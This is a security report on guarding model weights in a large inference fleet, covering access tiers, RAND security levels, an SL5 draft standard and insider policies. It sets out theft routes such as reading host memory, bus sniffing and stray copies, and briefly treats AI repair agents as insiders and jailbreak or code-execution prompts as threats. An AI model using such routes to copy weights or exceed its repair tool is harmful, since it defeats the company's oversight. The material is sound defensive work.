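# Protecting model weights in production inference fleets

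## Where the weights sit in a serving fleet and who looks after it

An inference fleet is the set of machines on which a company runs a trained AI model for its users. Engineers call this inference, or serving, to distinguish it from training. When someone types a question into a chatbot, or a program calls the model over the internet, some of these machines compute the answer using the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its time, take up terabytes of storage.

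The weights are worth stealing because they hold most of what the company paid for. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs suitable hardware and knowledge of the architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) to run the model. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The company can no longer monitor how the stolen model is used, and the thief can remove its safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights. Nobody can take back a leaked copy, and by 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The press reports it cites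 concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

To sell the use of its model, a company has to keep the weights in readable form on machines that answer outside requests, and people have to keep those machines running day and night. If it only wanted to own the model, it could keep one encrypted copy in a vault.

### An example fleet

Suppose a company's model has 2 trillion weights. During training, each weight is a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the weights take up 4 terabytes (TB). The saved file, called a checkpoint, also contains about 16 TB of optimiser state, which here consists of two four-byte running averages for every weight. The next round of training uses these averages to adjust the weights, but serving never uses them.

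For serving, the company quantises the model, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the model to 2 TB but slightly reduces its quality. The company splits each copy across two machines, called serving hosts, each of which holds a 1 TB part called a shard. The fleet has 4,000 hosts and therefore 2,000 complete copies of the model. At any hour, some of the 150 engineers on the on-call rota must be ready to answer an alarm.

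Someone can get the whole model by copying the weights from two hosts that work as a pair, or 0.05 per cent of the fleet. If the company splits every copy of the model at the same point, two hosts picked at random will also hold both halves about half the time.

### From training storage to the accelerator

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones: storage, computing, management, and an access zone that faces the outside. The weights begin in the storage zone, typically in object storage, a service that writes and fetches each file as a single unit. In a company that follows ordinary good practice, the service encrypts the file, and a separate key management system (KMS) holds the key and controls who may use it. Someone who removes a disk from the rack therefore can't read the weights,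 but an account with permission to fetch the file and use the key can.

Next, a conversion job reads the training checkpoint, discards the optimiser state, reduces each weight to 8 bits, splits the result into two shards and writes them out. Reducing precision requires arithmetic, which is impractically slow on encrypted numbers, so the machine running the job works on unencrypted weights throughout. The job runs perhaps once per release, on very few machines.

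The converted model goes into release storage, a second store from which the fleet takes whatever version the company has approved. This store usually has replicas near each site. The model is encrypted again in release storage, and again on the network as each host downloads its shard. The host keeps the shard on its own disk so that it doesn't have to download it again after a restart. When the serving software starts, the host gets the key from the KMS, decrypts the shard into main memory and sends it over the PCIe bus, an internal connection, to its accelerators. Accelerators are the GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic, and each has its own fast memory.

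The weights are plaintext from main memory onward. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the host copies them to the accelerators once, at start-up. They stay there for as long as the service runs, and the chips read them on every pass through the model. In most deployments the copy also crosses the bus unencrypted, and the paper cites earlier work in which a passive listener on the bus reconstructed a neural network without loss. Some deployments use hardware enclaves, which restrict who can read accelerator memory but leave its contents in plaintext, because decrypting every weight on every pass would be too slow.

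| Place | What it holds in the example fleet | State of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | 4 TB of weights, about 16 TB of optimiser state | Encrypted; readable to accounts that may use the key |
| Conversion job | 4 TB in, 2 TB out | Readable while the job runs |
| Release storage | 2 TB, plus replicas | Encrypted; readable to hosts and accounts that may use the key |
| Host disk | 1 TB on each of 4,000 hosts | Encrypted until the host starts the model |
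| Main memory | Up to 1 TB per host, during loading | Readable |
| Accelerator memory | 1 TB per host, for as long as the model serves | Readable |

Encryption protects the weights well until they reach the host but rather badly on it, despite what the entry for the host's disk suggests. A host must be able to decrypt its own disk to start the model without a person present. Anyone with full administrator rights on an ordinary host can therefore do whatever the serving software does, including obtaining the key, and can read the weights directly from memory once the model has loaded.

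The path also leaves out stray copies. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back. RAND includes stealing additional, less secure copies among its 38 ways to steal weights, and notes that one such copy undoes excellent security everywhere else.

### Who looks after the hosts

Machines at this density break often. Guo and Tomlinson say hardware failures in AI data centres happen daily, sometimes hourly. One failure an hour across 4,000 hosts comes to 8,760 a year, or a little over two per host, which is enough work for several kinds of operator.

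When an accelerator fails at night, the alarm goes to the service on-call engineer, whose job is to keep requests flowing. The engineer checks error rates, steers traffic away from the affected pair and restarts the serving software, going back to the old version if a new one caused the trouble. These steps usually fix the problem.

If the restart fails, a platform engineer takes over. Platform engineers look after everything underneath the service: the operating system, the accelerator drivers, and the scheduler that decides which host runs what. Repairing a driver usually takes administrator rights, which platform engineers tend to hold on very many hosts at once. They also use the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each host's motherboard that works independently of the operating system. Through it, an administrator can switch the host off and on, change how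 it boots and replace its firmware. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware, including this controller's, among the most significant threats to an AI data centre because they happen below the level at which most security software operates.

Data-centre technicians maintain the accelerators and other hardware, swapping chips, disks and whole boards. A technician may have no account on the host but physically handles the hardware, possibly including a faulty disk with a shard of the weights on it. In a rented building, the technician usually works for someone other than the fleet's operator.

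Two other roles hardly figure in the night's events but matter a great deal to the fleet's security. A release engineer takes an approved checkpoint through conversion and out to the hosts, usually a handful first and then the rest, and does the same for new versions of the serving software. Whoever controls that process chooses the code that runs next to the weights on all 4,000 machines. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval before any model reaches production, mainly to prevent someone from deploying the wrong one by accident. A key administrator writes the rules in the KMS that determine which hosts and accounts can use which key. This administrator might never log on to a serving host, but can open the weights to anyone by changing a rule.

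Automated agents do more and more of the routine maintenance. A simple one is a script that detects a failing host, takes it out of service, restarts it and opens a repair ticket. A more capable one is an AI model that reads the logs, diagnoses the cause and runs commands to fix it. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders alongside employees, contractors and administrators. That seems right, since an agent that can repair any host has roughly the powers of a platform engineer and can work around the clock.

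In the example fleet, the 150 people on the rota are the service and platform engineers, and the release engineers, key administrators and technicians are additional. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting the number of people with authorised access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Whether the 150 count against that limit depends on what access means. None of them needs to read the weights to do the work described above, and RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require free read access to them. On an ordinary host, though, administrator rights include that access whether or not the job requires it.

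### How serving differs from training

Jain and colleagues contrast training with serving mainly by where and when each happens. Training runs on a few closely controlled, purpose-built clusters. Serving has to follow demand, so it spreads over many sites and several kinds of hardware, much of it rented from cloud companies that own the servers and the cables between them.

Weights change continuously during training, so pieces copied on different days do not fit together. During serving, the same 2 TB stays loaded and unchanged through millions of requests, so an attacker who can copy only a little at a time can do so over weeks and assemble the pieces afterwards. Fixed weights also help the defender. Nobody has a legitimate reason to alter the weights on a serving host, and only the serving software has a reason to read them, so any other access stands out. Jain and colleagues therefore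 call inference both a high-risk phase and the most tractable one to protect in software.

Serving hosts also process text from strangers. A gateway in the access zone checks requests and limits their rate before routing them onward, but the text still reaches software that runs on the same hosts as the weights. RAND's list of attacks includes prompts that cause the serving software to execute code.

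The failure of a single host is a weak reason to give on-call engineers broad powers, though people often justify those powers by the pressure to restore service. Losing one host takes down one of 2,000 copies of the model and leaves its partner host idle, and the other 1,999 copies absorb the traffic. Training is more fragile in this respect, as Guo and Tomlinson note that a single failed machine can stop a run of several weeks. Serving becomes urgent when many hosts fail for one reason, such as a bad release or a KMS fault that prevents restarted hosts from loading the model. Customers notice within minutes, and the engineers on shift want the widest access they can get just when their colleagues are least inclined to question a request for it.

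### Access tiers and security levels

Two general schemes help decide how much to restrict each machine and person. One ranks the systems inside a company, and the other rates the company's protection by which attackers it could stop.

An access tier is a group of systems and accounts that get equal protection and that no less protected group may control. Microsoft popularised the idea for office networks. Tier 0 covers the directory that holds everyone's accounts and permissions, Tier 1 covers servers and applications, and Tier 2 covers staff computers. Under Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*, a Tier 0 administrator may not log on to a Tier 1 or Tier 2 machine, because a logon can leave credentials behind for whoever controls that machine. UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* treats all Tier 0 systems as equally sensitive because each effectively controls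 the others. Its Tier 0 includes the directory administrators, the backup servers and the servers that distribute software, since whoever can install software on a machine controls it.

Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* has since replaced the tiers with planes. A control plane decides who gets access, a management plane runs the machines, and a data and workload plane holds the valuable assets. As before, nobody may gain control of a higher plane from a lower one. The newest version, Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture*, lists AI models among the assets in the data and workload plane and AI agents among the routes an attacker might take. The weights are the company's most valuable asset, but they sit in the lowest plane because the planes are ranked by power over other systems. A system that can grant access to the weights therefore ranks above the machine that holds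 them.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. Insiders are covered only from SL3 up, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND does not offer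 the levels as a compliance standard, so assigning a company a level is a matter of judgement.

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below SL3. A Reuters summary, in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and says that Reuters could not verify them. Anthropic disputes the ratings, saying that RAND carried out the reviews without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The ratings are at least plausible given Thiergart's informal estimate in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. If both are about right, the two companies have risen by at most one level in a year and a half.

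Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 is firmer evidence than either. As Faisal describes it, the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. For a serving fleet, insiders are the harder problem, because a dishonest platform engineer already has administrator rights that an outsider would have to gain.

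Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, lists her remedies: cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers, and restricting what employees can access. These measures could slow the companies' work on new models.

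## Assigning hosts and roles to access tiers

Restricting what employees can access, the last of Rosen's remedies, begins with finding out what each of them can access now. Job titles are a poor guide, since one site-reliability engineer may have administrator rights on a thousand serving hosts while another can only view some charts and press a restart button. A machine's original purpose is no more reliable, because a server bought to collect temperature readings may run a program with full rights on every host in the fleet.

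### Two questions about every system and account

A company can assign tiers by asking what each system or account can read and what it can change. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every system that stores, moves, runs or manages the model, and every human or automated account that can act on one of those systems. Backup servers and suppliers' remote-support accounts are easy to forget.
2. Record whether each one can read a full copy of the weights, one shard or nothing.
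3. Record whether each one can change the software, keys or policy of anything on the list.
4. Put everything that can read weights in the top tier. Then add everything that can change something already there, and repeat until a pass adds nothing new.
5. If the top tier is too large, take rights away and go back to step 2.

Step 2 considers everything an account can reach across all machines. An engineer with administrator rights on two paired hosts can read a full copy of the weights, even though each host holds only half. An account that can reach only one shard still belongs in the top tier, because the shard is half the model, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities in some architectures. Access to stray files also counts. If the serving software crashes while loading the weights, the operating system may write the contents of main memory,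 including weights, to a crash file.

Step 3 needs a broad definition of change. Software includes firmware, drivers and boot settings, and policy includes firewall rules, approval rules and the settings that control what gets logged. RAND's list of sensitive interactions is similarly broad and includes editing any code or configuration file that affects the system's security.

In the example fleet, the top tier starts with training storage, the conversion machines, release storage, the 4,000 hosts and every platform engineer with administrator rights. The first pass adds the KMS and its administrators, the scheduler, the release engineers and their tools, the baseboard controllers, and any repair agent that can run arbitrary commands. The second adds the directory that holds these people's accounts and the servers that install software on their laptops. The third adds the help desk, if its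 staff can reset a KMS administrator's password and second login factor.

The top tier now includes people who don't work with model weights. Labeling them low-tier wouldn't stop an attacker who took over their accounts, so the company has to remove the rights that put them there. For example, it can give the fleet its own directory and issue administrators separate laptops and login keys that the help desk can't reset.

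A middle tier is possible because some rights fall short of control. An engineer who can only propose changes to the serving software doesn't control it, as long as someone in the top tier must approve each change and nobody can bypass the approval. RAND's examples of bypasses are a "force submit" button, direct access to the files, and a known flaw in the approval tool. An on-call engineer who can only switch a host between approved versions doesn't control the host either. But if the approved list includes an old version with a known security hole, the engineer can bring the hole back, so only the top tier should be able to edit the list.

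The example fleet needs only three tiers. Tier 0 contains everything the five steps place in the top tier. Tier 1 contains the systems and people that run the service using only actions that Tier 0 has fixed in advance. Tier 2 is the rest of the company. The numbering comes from Microsoft's older scheme, but the contents of the tiers differ.

### Serving hosts and training storage

This procedure puts serving hosts in Tier 0 with training storage because each host can read a shard of the model weights, though there are good reasons to object to this placement.

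Training storage holds more than a serving host, where a thief gets only one model, which outsiders can already query. Besides the released model's weights, it has checkpoints of unreleased models and the optimiser state, which lets a thief resume training where the company stopped. Training code and experimental results are usually close by. In a later report on the techniques and design know-how that drive AI progress, RAND observes that a company can centralise and secure its weights, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

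Tampering also does more harm in training than in serving. An altered training checkpoint may affect every model the company later builds from it, whereas altered weights on one serving host affect the answers from only one copy in 2,000, until the host next loads a clean shard.

The most likely objection from operations teams is that strict rules slow repair. At SL3, RAND requires security staff to review every sensitive action before it takes effect, and accepts that this may cause significant delay. If the review takes a full day and every one of the fleet's hourly failures needs it, 24 hosts are waiting at any time, which idles 24 of the 2,000 copies, or 1.2 per cent of capacity. That loss is modest, and most failures need no such review because a restart fixes them. A company can keep the strict rules for ordinary repairs and set up break-glass access, an emergency route past normal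 approval that someone reviews afterwards, for faults that take down much of the fleet.

The main argument for the same tier is that one stolen copy is a complete loss, wherever it was stolen from. RAND wrote its benchmarks for five environments (training, research, internal deployment, public access through an API, and deployment on another organisation's premises), and it gives a single list of measures for each security level, with no lighter list for public serving. Its SL3 restrictions cover all interfaces to all copies. The serving copy is also more convenient to steal because it is half the size and ready to run, and it sits on machines that are more exposed to outsiders and staff.

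At SL5, RAND wants weights kept on a network with no outside connection, "except for production use", and says that production models need more research and development before they can meet the level. The exception is practical, since a model that the public uses has to be online, and RAND doesn't suggest that a production copy matters less.

A third position assigns the host and its operators to tiers separately. The host stays in Tier 0 because it holds readable weights. An operator who cannot reach those weights or change what runs beside them belongs in Tier 1. In discussing its experts' disagreement over headcount, RAND says that more constrained interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, which lends this position some support. Its weakness is that it depends on the operator's rights really being gone. The company therefore has to build tools that carry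 out repairs on the operator's behalf, and those tools become Tier 0 systems with bugs of their own.

The split is still the best of the three options. Training storage deserves extra protection, especially against tampering, as the arguments for a lower tier hold, but that is no reason to protect the serving copy less against theft. A company can meet both needs by dividing Tier 0 into compartments for training, serving and control (keys, accounts and software release). All three get the same protection against reading, and an account in one has no rights in the others. An attacker who takes over a serving host then gets a shard and perhaps its partner, but no route to unreleased models. Training storage also has a rule that nobody may overwrite an existing checkpoint.

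### RAND's limits on who may touch the weights

RAND's SL3 benchmark is the most detailed public attempt to set limits on how many people may have each kind of access to model weights. It forbids even authorised users to read any copy of the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them. People may work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard. RAND suggests three kinds of interface, limits how many people may use two of them, and separately limits how many people can make copies.

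| Kind of access at SL3 | Most people allowed | Who it would cover in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Services that the security team has certified as hard to abuse | No number given | The public, through the chatbot or API; all 150 on the rota, if their repair tools pass the review |
| Running one's own code on the weights, with a cap on output | 100 | Researchers |
| Working freely on an isolated network | 50 | Researchers; no serving host qualifies, because it answers outside requests |
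| Making copies of the weights | 20 | Release engineers, key administrators and anyone with administrator rights on the hosts |

The cap of 100 doesn't apply to the 150 people on the rota, because none of them needs to run arbitrary code on the weights, so the company doesn't have to drop 50 of them to meet it. If every tool they use is a certified service, RAND sets no limit on their number. If they have administrator rights, RAND's ban on direct reading excludes them, however few they are.

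The cap of 20 is the hardest to meet. Suppose that 110 of the 150 are service engineers and 40 are platform engineers with administrator rights, and that the company also has 8 release engineers and 6 key administrators. Anyone who can read the memory of paired hosts can make a copy, so the platform engineers, release engineers and key administrators, 54 people in all, can now do so. Taking administrator rights away from the platform engineers leaves 14 people, and the other six places have to cover the people who run training storage and anyone who may use break-glass access.

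Repair tools are hard to certify because small outputs can add up to a large leak. RAND gives the example of code that returns one weight per request, which looks harmless until a user makes two trillion requests. A diagnostic tool that shows an engineer a small piece of a host's memory has the same flaw. RAND adds that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, don't qualify as any of the three kinds of interface because they give full access to the weights. A platform team that moves to certified tools will probably lose some tools it relies on.

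At SL3, nobody has permanent access, and people must renew their permissions periodically. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. Employees with access to weights or any sensitive system must go through extensive screening every six months, which would mean 300 screenings a year for the whole rota. Machines that store weights may not run less secure applications, so the company can't use idle time on the serving hosts for unrelated batch jobs.

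RAND's figures of 100, 50 and 20 are best read as informed judgement about what a large company could manage in 2024, since RAND does not derive them from a calculation. The ban on direct reading has a firmer basis, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it.

### The SL5 draft's zones and personnel levels

The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further and seems at first to settle the dispute over tiers. This first draft of the standard adds SL5 guidance to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

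The draft describes a network with no outside connections that contains isolated zones called Weight Enclaves. These are parts of a building's network, not the enclaves inside chips. Every system that needs direct access to the weights goes into a Weight Enclave, including systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings. Like the five steps above, this sorts systems by access, not by purpose. Only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave, and interactive coding sessions are not allowed there. Each zone stays within one building and has no direct network link to any other zone. The limit on outgoing data is deliberately too low for a model's weights, so the weights, like anything else over the limit, have to travel on encrypted disks.

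The draft also gives every job in the company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the job's access to the protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | What the draft attaches to it |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access, a background disclosure form, a standard confidentiality agreement, and rescreening every 18 months |
| SenL-3 | A duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
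| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with referees, notice of travel, and acceptance of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Custody of weights, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company, and rescreening every 13 months |

Two people must authorise operations on weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. SenL-5 holders may enter the protected rooms without an escort, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and the supplier's engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort. Two authorised people must be present in the rooms at all times.

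Staffing these rules would be expensive. Keeping two custodians on site around the clock takes 17,520 working hours a year, or about ten full-time people per building, not counting repair work. In the example fleet, where a host fails every hour, the custodians would spend much of their time escorting technicians. The draft is less strict about rescreening, though, than RAND's SL3, which calls for it every six months. Thiergart and colleagues rely instead on continuous monitoring, and they concede that private background checks may not be enough against the most capable states without government help.

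The draft doesn't cover the example fleet. It applies to model development, training and internal deployment, on a network with no publicly accessible components. It is written mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, where a model is expected to be worth more for internal research than for sale. MATS, a research training programme, likewise describes the aim as SL5 for companies' "core internal operations" in its profile of one co-author. So the inference that the draft groups with training is the kind that serves a company's own researchers. The draft supports grouping systems by their access to weights, but it doesn't address whether a fleet that serves the public can follow its other rules.

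Some companies are nonetheless moving in this direction. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to move inference systems into isolated environments soon. It admits it has given less attention to the matching physical security, and it does not say whether these systems would serve the public or only its own staff.

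### Insiders in developers' safety frameworks

A tier scheme has to make an assumption about how dishonest the company's own staff might be. Developers publish their assumptions in safety frameworks, the policies that tie a company's precautions to its models' capabilities. Anthropic's assumption about insiders has changed between versions of its framework.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. At that time, the company's ASL-3 Security Standard required it to protect model weights from a list of attackers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, quotes the list, which includes criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". The same passage promises controls against "basic insider risk" but excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Before version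 2.2, the exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At ASL-3, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards on almost any subject) was more likely than theft to cause this. It also argued that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much.

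Both reasons make sense for that particular danger. But the excluded insiders are the employees who can steal the model. In the example fleet these are the platform engineers, release engineers and key administrators, the same people a tier scheme is meant to restrict. The reasoning is also weaker if the concern is that a rival state will take one copy for its own use, because a single thief is then enough.

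The version in force since 8 July 2026 no longer lists controls for future levels. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and its August risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders. A separate column of the policy recommends more ambitious measures for the whole industry. Once AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not do much to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security of roughly SL4, along with internal barriers and monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. It does not promise to meet these recommendations alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that earlier versions tied such measures to a commitment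 to pause development, and that Anthropic has dropped this commitment without lowering its existing protections.

Anthropic plans to address insider threats mostly through surveillance. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. This should help against sabotage, which can take a long time to cause damage. It helps less against theft from a serving host, because the thief may have copied the weights out before anyone reads the alert.

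In its framework, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks for insider-threat measures and limits on "unmonitored internal access" to unreleased weights. This implies that monitored access is acceptable, which is a weaker standard than RAND's ban on direct reading. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI in October 2026 prompted researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can access.

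A company can use this procedure without planning for the same insiders as its framework does. The tiers are the same whether the threat is a disgruntled engineer or an outsider with that engineer's stolen password. RAND similarly says that measures against insiders also work against attackers who pose as them.

### Tiers for the example fleet

The table applies the procedure to the fleet after the company removes administrator rights from the rota and splits Tier 0 into compartments.

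| System or role | What it can read | What it can change | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training storage | Full copies, including unreleased models | Nothing elsewhere | 0, training |
| Conversion machines | Full copy | The version that the fleet will load | 0, training |
| Release storage | Full copy | Nothing elsewhere | 0, serving |
| 4,000 serving hosts | One shard each | Nothing elsewhere | 0, serving |
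| Repair tool that acts on hosts | Up to a full copy, if someone subverts it | Software on any host | 0, serving |
| Scheduler and release system | Nothing directly | Software on every host | 0, control |
| Baseboard controllers and their network | Nothing directly | Firmware and boot settings | 0, control |
| KMS and the fleet's own directory | Nothing directly | Keys, accounts and policy | 0, control |
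| 8 release engineers | Nothing directly | Software on every host, with a second approval | 0, control |
| 6 key administrators | Nothing until they change a rule | Keys and policy, with a second approval | 0, control |
| 40 platform engineers | Nothing | Only what the repair tool allows | 1 |
| 110 service engineers | Nothing | Traffic, restarts and a choice of approved versions | 1 |
| AI agent limited to the repair tool | Nothing | Only what the repair tool allows | 1 |
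| Data-centre technicians | Encrypted disks only | Hardware, on hosts that have lost access to their keys | 1, in pairs |
| Request gateway | Nothing (users' text only) | Which requests reach which host | 1 |
| Office laptops, ticketing, billing | Nothing | Nothing in Tiers 0 or 1 | 2 |

Technicians can change hardware, which the procedure would normally treat as control of the host. They stay in Tier 1 only if the company cuts the host off from the KMS before they touch it and checks the host before it gets a key again. Otherwise, they belong in Tier 0. The AI agent is in Tier 1 only because of the tool it must use. If someone gives it an ordinary command line on the hosts, even to speed up a difficult repair, the agent and everyone who can edit its instructions move to Tier 0 immediately.

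A company can tell from day-to-day evidence when it has put something in the wrong tier. The most common sign is a low-tier tool that can change a high-tier host. For example, a monitoring program may run on every serving host with administrator rights and take its updates from the same server that updates the office laptops. That server belongs in Tier 0, even though it looks like Tier 2. A ticketing system that can start automatic repairs has the same problem, because anyone who can write a ticket can influence a privileged program. Under Microsoft's rule about logons, another sign is a Tier 0 password that has ever worked on an office laptop, since an attacker who takes over the laptop may have the password.

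Weekly use of break-glass access or a long queue of exception requests suggests that a tier is too strict. If engineers need break-glass access every week, the ordinary tools don't cover their routine work, and they will soon look for less visible ways around the rules. The company should add a safe action for that work to the repair tool and keep the host in its current tier.

A direct test of the tier assignments is to give someone a Tier 1 account and have them try to reach a shard. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a similar exercise, in which a well-funded outside team gets employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. In the example fleet, the team should start with an ordinary service engineer's account, because there are 110 service engineers and an attacker needs to steal only one account. If the testers reach readable weights, the service engineers effectively have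 Tier 0 access.

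## Releasing models and repairing hosts without reading the weights

A service engineer belongs in Tier 1 only if none of their tools ever outputs readable weights, from when a host receives its shard until a technician takes the host apart.

### Approving and counting copies

At SL3, RAND recommends that each intentional copy of the full weights be approved by several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the company monitors and records the copying. Otherwise the weights stay in a few centrally managed places.

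Applying this rule to each copy separately would require 2,000 approvals for every new model in the example fleet, and another each time a replacement host downloaded a shard. One approval per release, with a ceiling on the number of copies, satisfies the rule and is practical. Suppose the company also keeps 40 empty spare hosts. The approval might allow 4,000 shards on serving hosts at any moment, plus one full copy in each replica of release storage. A spare that takes over from a failed host adds one shard to the count, and retiring the failed host removes one, so the replacement needs no new approval.

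Three people should handle each release request. A release engineer names the exact file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A second release engineer checks that the hash belongs to the model the company means to release, and the security chief approves the number of copies. The permission to copy expires when the rollout ends, perhaps after three days.

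The company can do most of the counting with the KMS. If each host encrypts the shard on its disk under its own key, the list of live keys is also a register of shards. The company can compare that list with its host inventory every day and investigate any key without a working host. The register doesn't show copies made after decryption, though. For those, RAND's SL2 lets companies either use a mechanism that blocks unapproved copies or search the network regularly. Blocking is better, because a thief can compress, split or re-encrypt a file so that a search misses it.

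### Admitting software to the hosts

The programs that run beside the weights need as much control as the weights do. In *Zero Touch Prod* (2019), Google site-reliability engineers Czapiński and Wolafka describe how the company's job control system, which starts programs on machines, can check that each program is traceable to its source code, that the code comes from approved places, and that a colleague has reviewed both the code and the settings. They add that these checks aren't enough, because an engineer can still stop a job or roll back to an unsafe old version.

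In the example fleet, a signing service can run these checks and attach a digital signature, and hosts can refuse anything unsigned. RAND also asks the company to keep a "gold image", a read-only master copy of all software that matters to the weights' security, and to compare it frequently with what is running. Code that handles the weights should use as little outside software as possible.

Operators need to automate restarts to keep up with security updates, even if they aren't worried about theft. RAND gives production systems 21 days to install updates at SL2, and seven days to install critical ones at SL3. Updating 4,000 hosts in seven days means restarting about 24 an hour, compared with the fleet's one failure an hour. Logging in to each host by hand would take up much of the rota staff's time.

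Updates can also go out too quickly. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had two large outages in late 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that each followed a configuration change sent to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. The company already released software in stages and rolled back automatically if something looked wrong, but it hadn't done this for configuration. It has since extended staged release to most of its configuration changes. A serving fleet should do the same with KMS rules, which are also configuration. If a rule were mistaken, hosts that had already loaded the model would keep running, but any host that restarted afterwards would stay down.

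### Running a host without a shell

An engineer who logs in to a host usually gets a shell, a command line where anyone with administrator rights can run a command that reads the weights. Google has tried to make shells unnecessary through a project called Zero Touch Prod. It requires every change to production, the systems that serve real users, to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass mechanism.

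Google mostly wanted to prevent accidents. Czapiński and Wolafka describe an engineer who mistypes a cluster's name and shuts down the wrong one, and another whose unreviewed clean-up script deletes data on every machine. They also calculate that if each engineer with dangerous access has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has a 1.4 per cent chance of at least one such outage, while 1,400 engineers have a chance above 75 per cent.

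The same calculation applies to theft, using the chance that someone steals an engineer's credentials instead of the chance of a mistake. Taking administrator rights away from the platform engineers cut the number of people who could copy the example fleet's weights from 54 to 14. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of having their credentials stolen, the chance of at least one theft falls from 5.3 to 1.4 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is invented, and the calculation treats each person's risk as independent, although one phishing campaign might catch several people. Still, the chance of theft falls roughly in proportion to the number of people who can copy the weights.

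To replace the shell, Google uses what it calls safe proxies. A proxy is a program that stands between the engineer and the machine. Google configures the machine to accept commands only from the proxy, which works through each request in order:

1. The engineer sends a command from a workstation to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy checks a written policy to see whether the engineer's group may run that command.
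3. If the policy calls for it, the proxy waits until someone in another named group approves.
4. The proxy runs the command, logs the result and returns the output to the engineer.

The proxy can also limit how quickly commands take effect, so a mistaken restart happens gradually. But it costs money to maintain, it can be a single point of failure, and an attacker who takes over the central machine may gain a lot. Google reduces that last risk by running each command with the engineer's own permissions, so the proxy has no high privileges to steal.

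Google's published example policy would not protect weights. Once a lead approves, an administrator can run the command-line tool for Borg, the system that runs jobs on Google's clusters, with any parameters. The administrator could use it to start a job that copies memory, and the policy would prevent this only if the lead noticed. The policy may be reasonable for preventing outages, since the lead can spot an obvious blunder.

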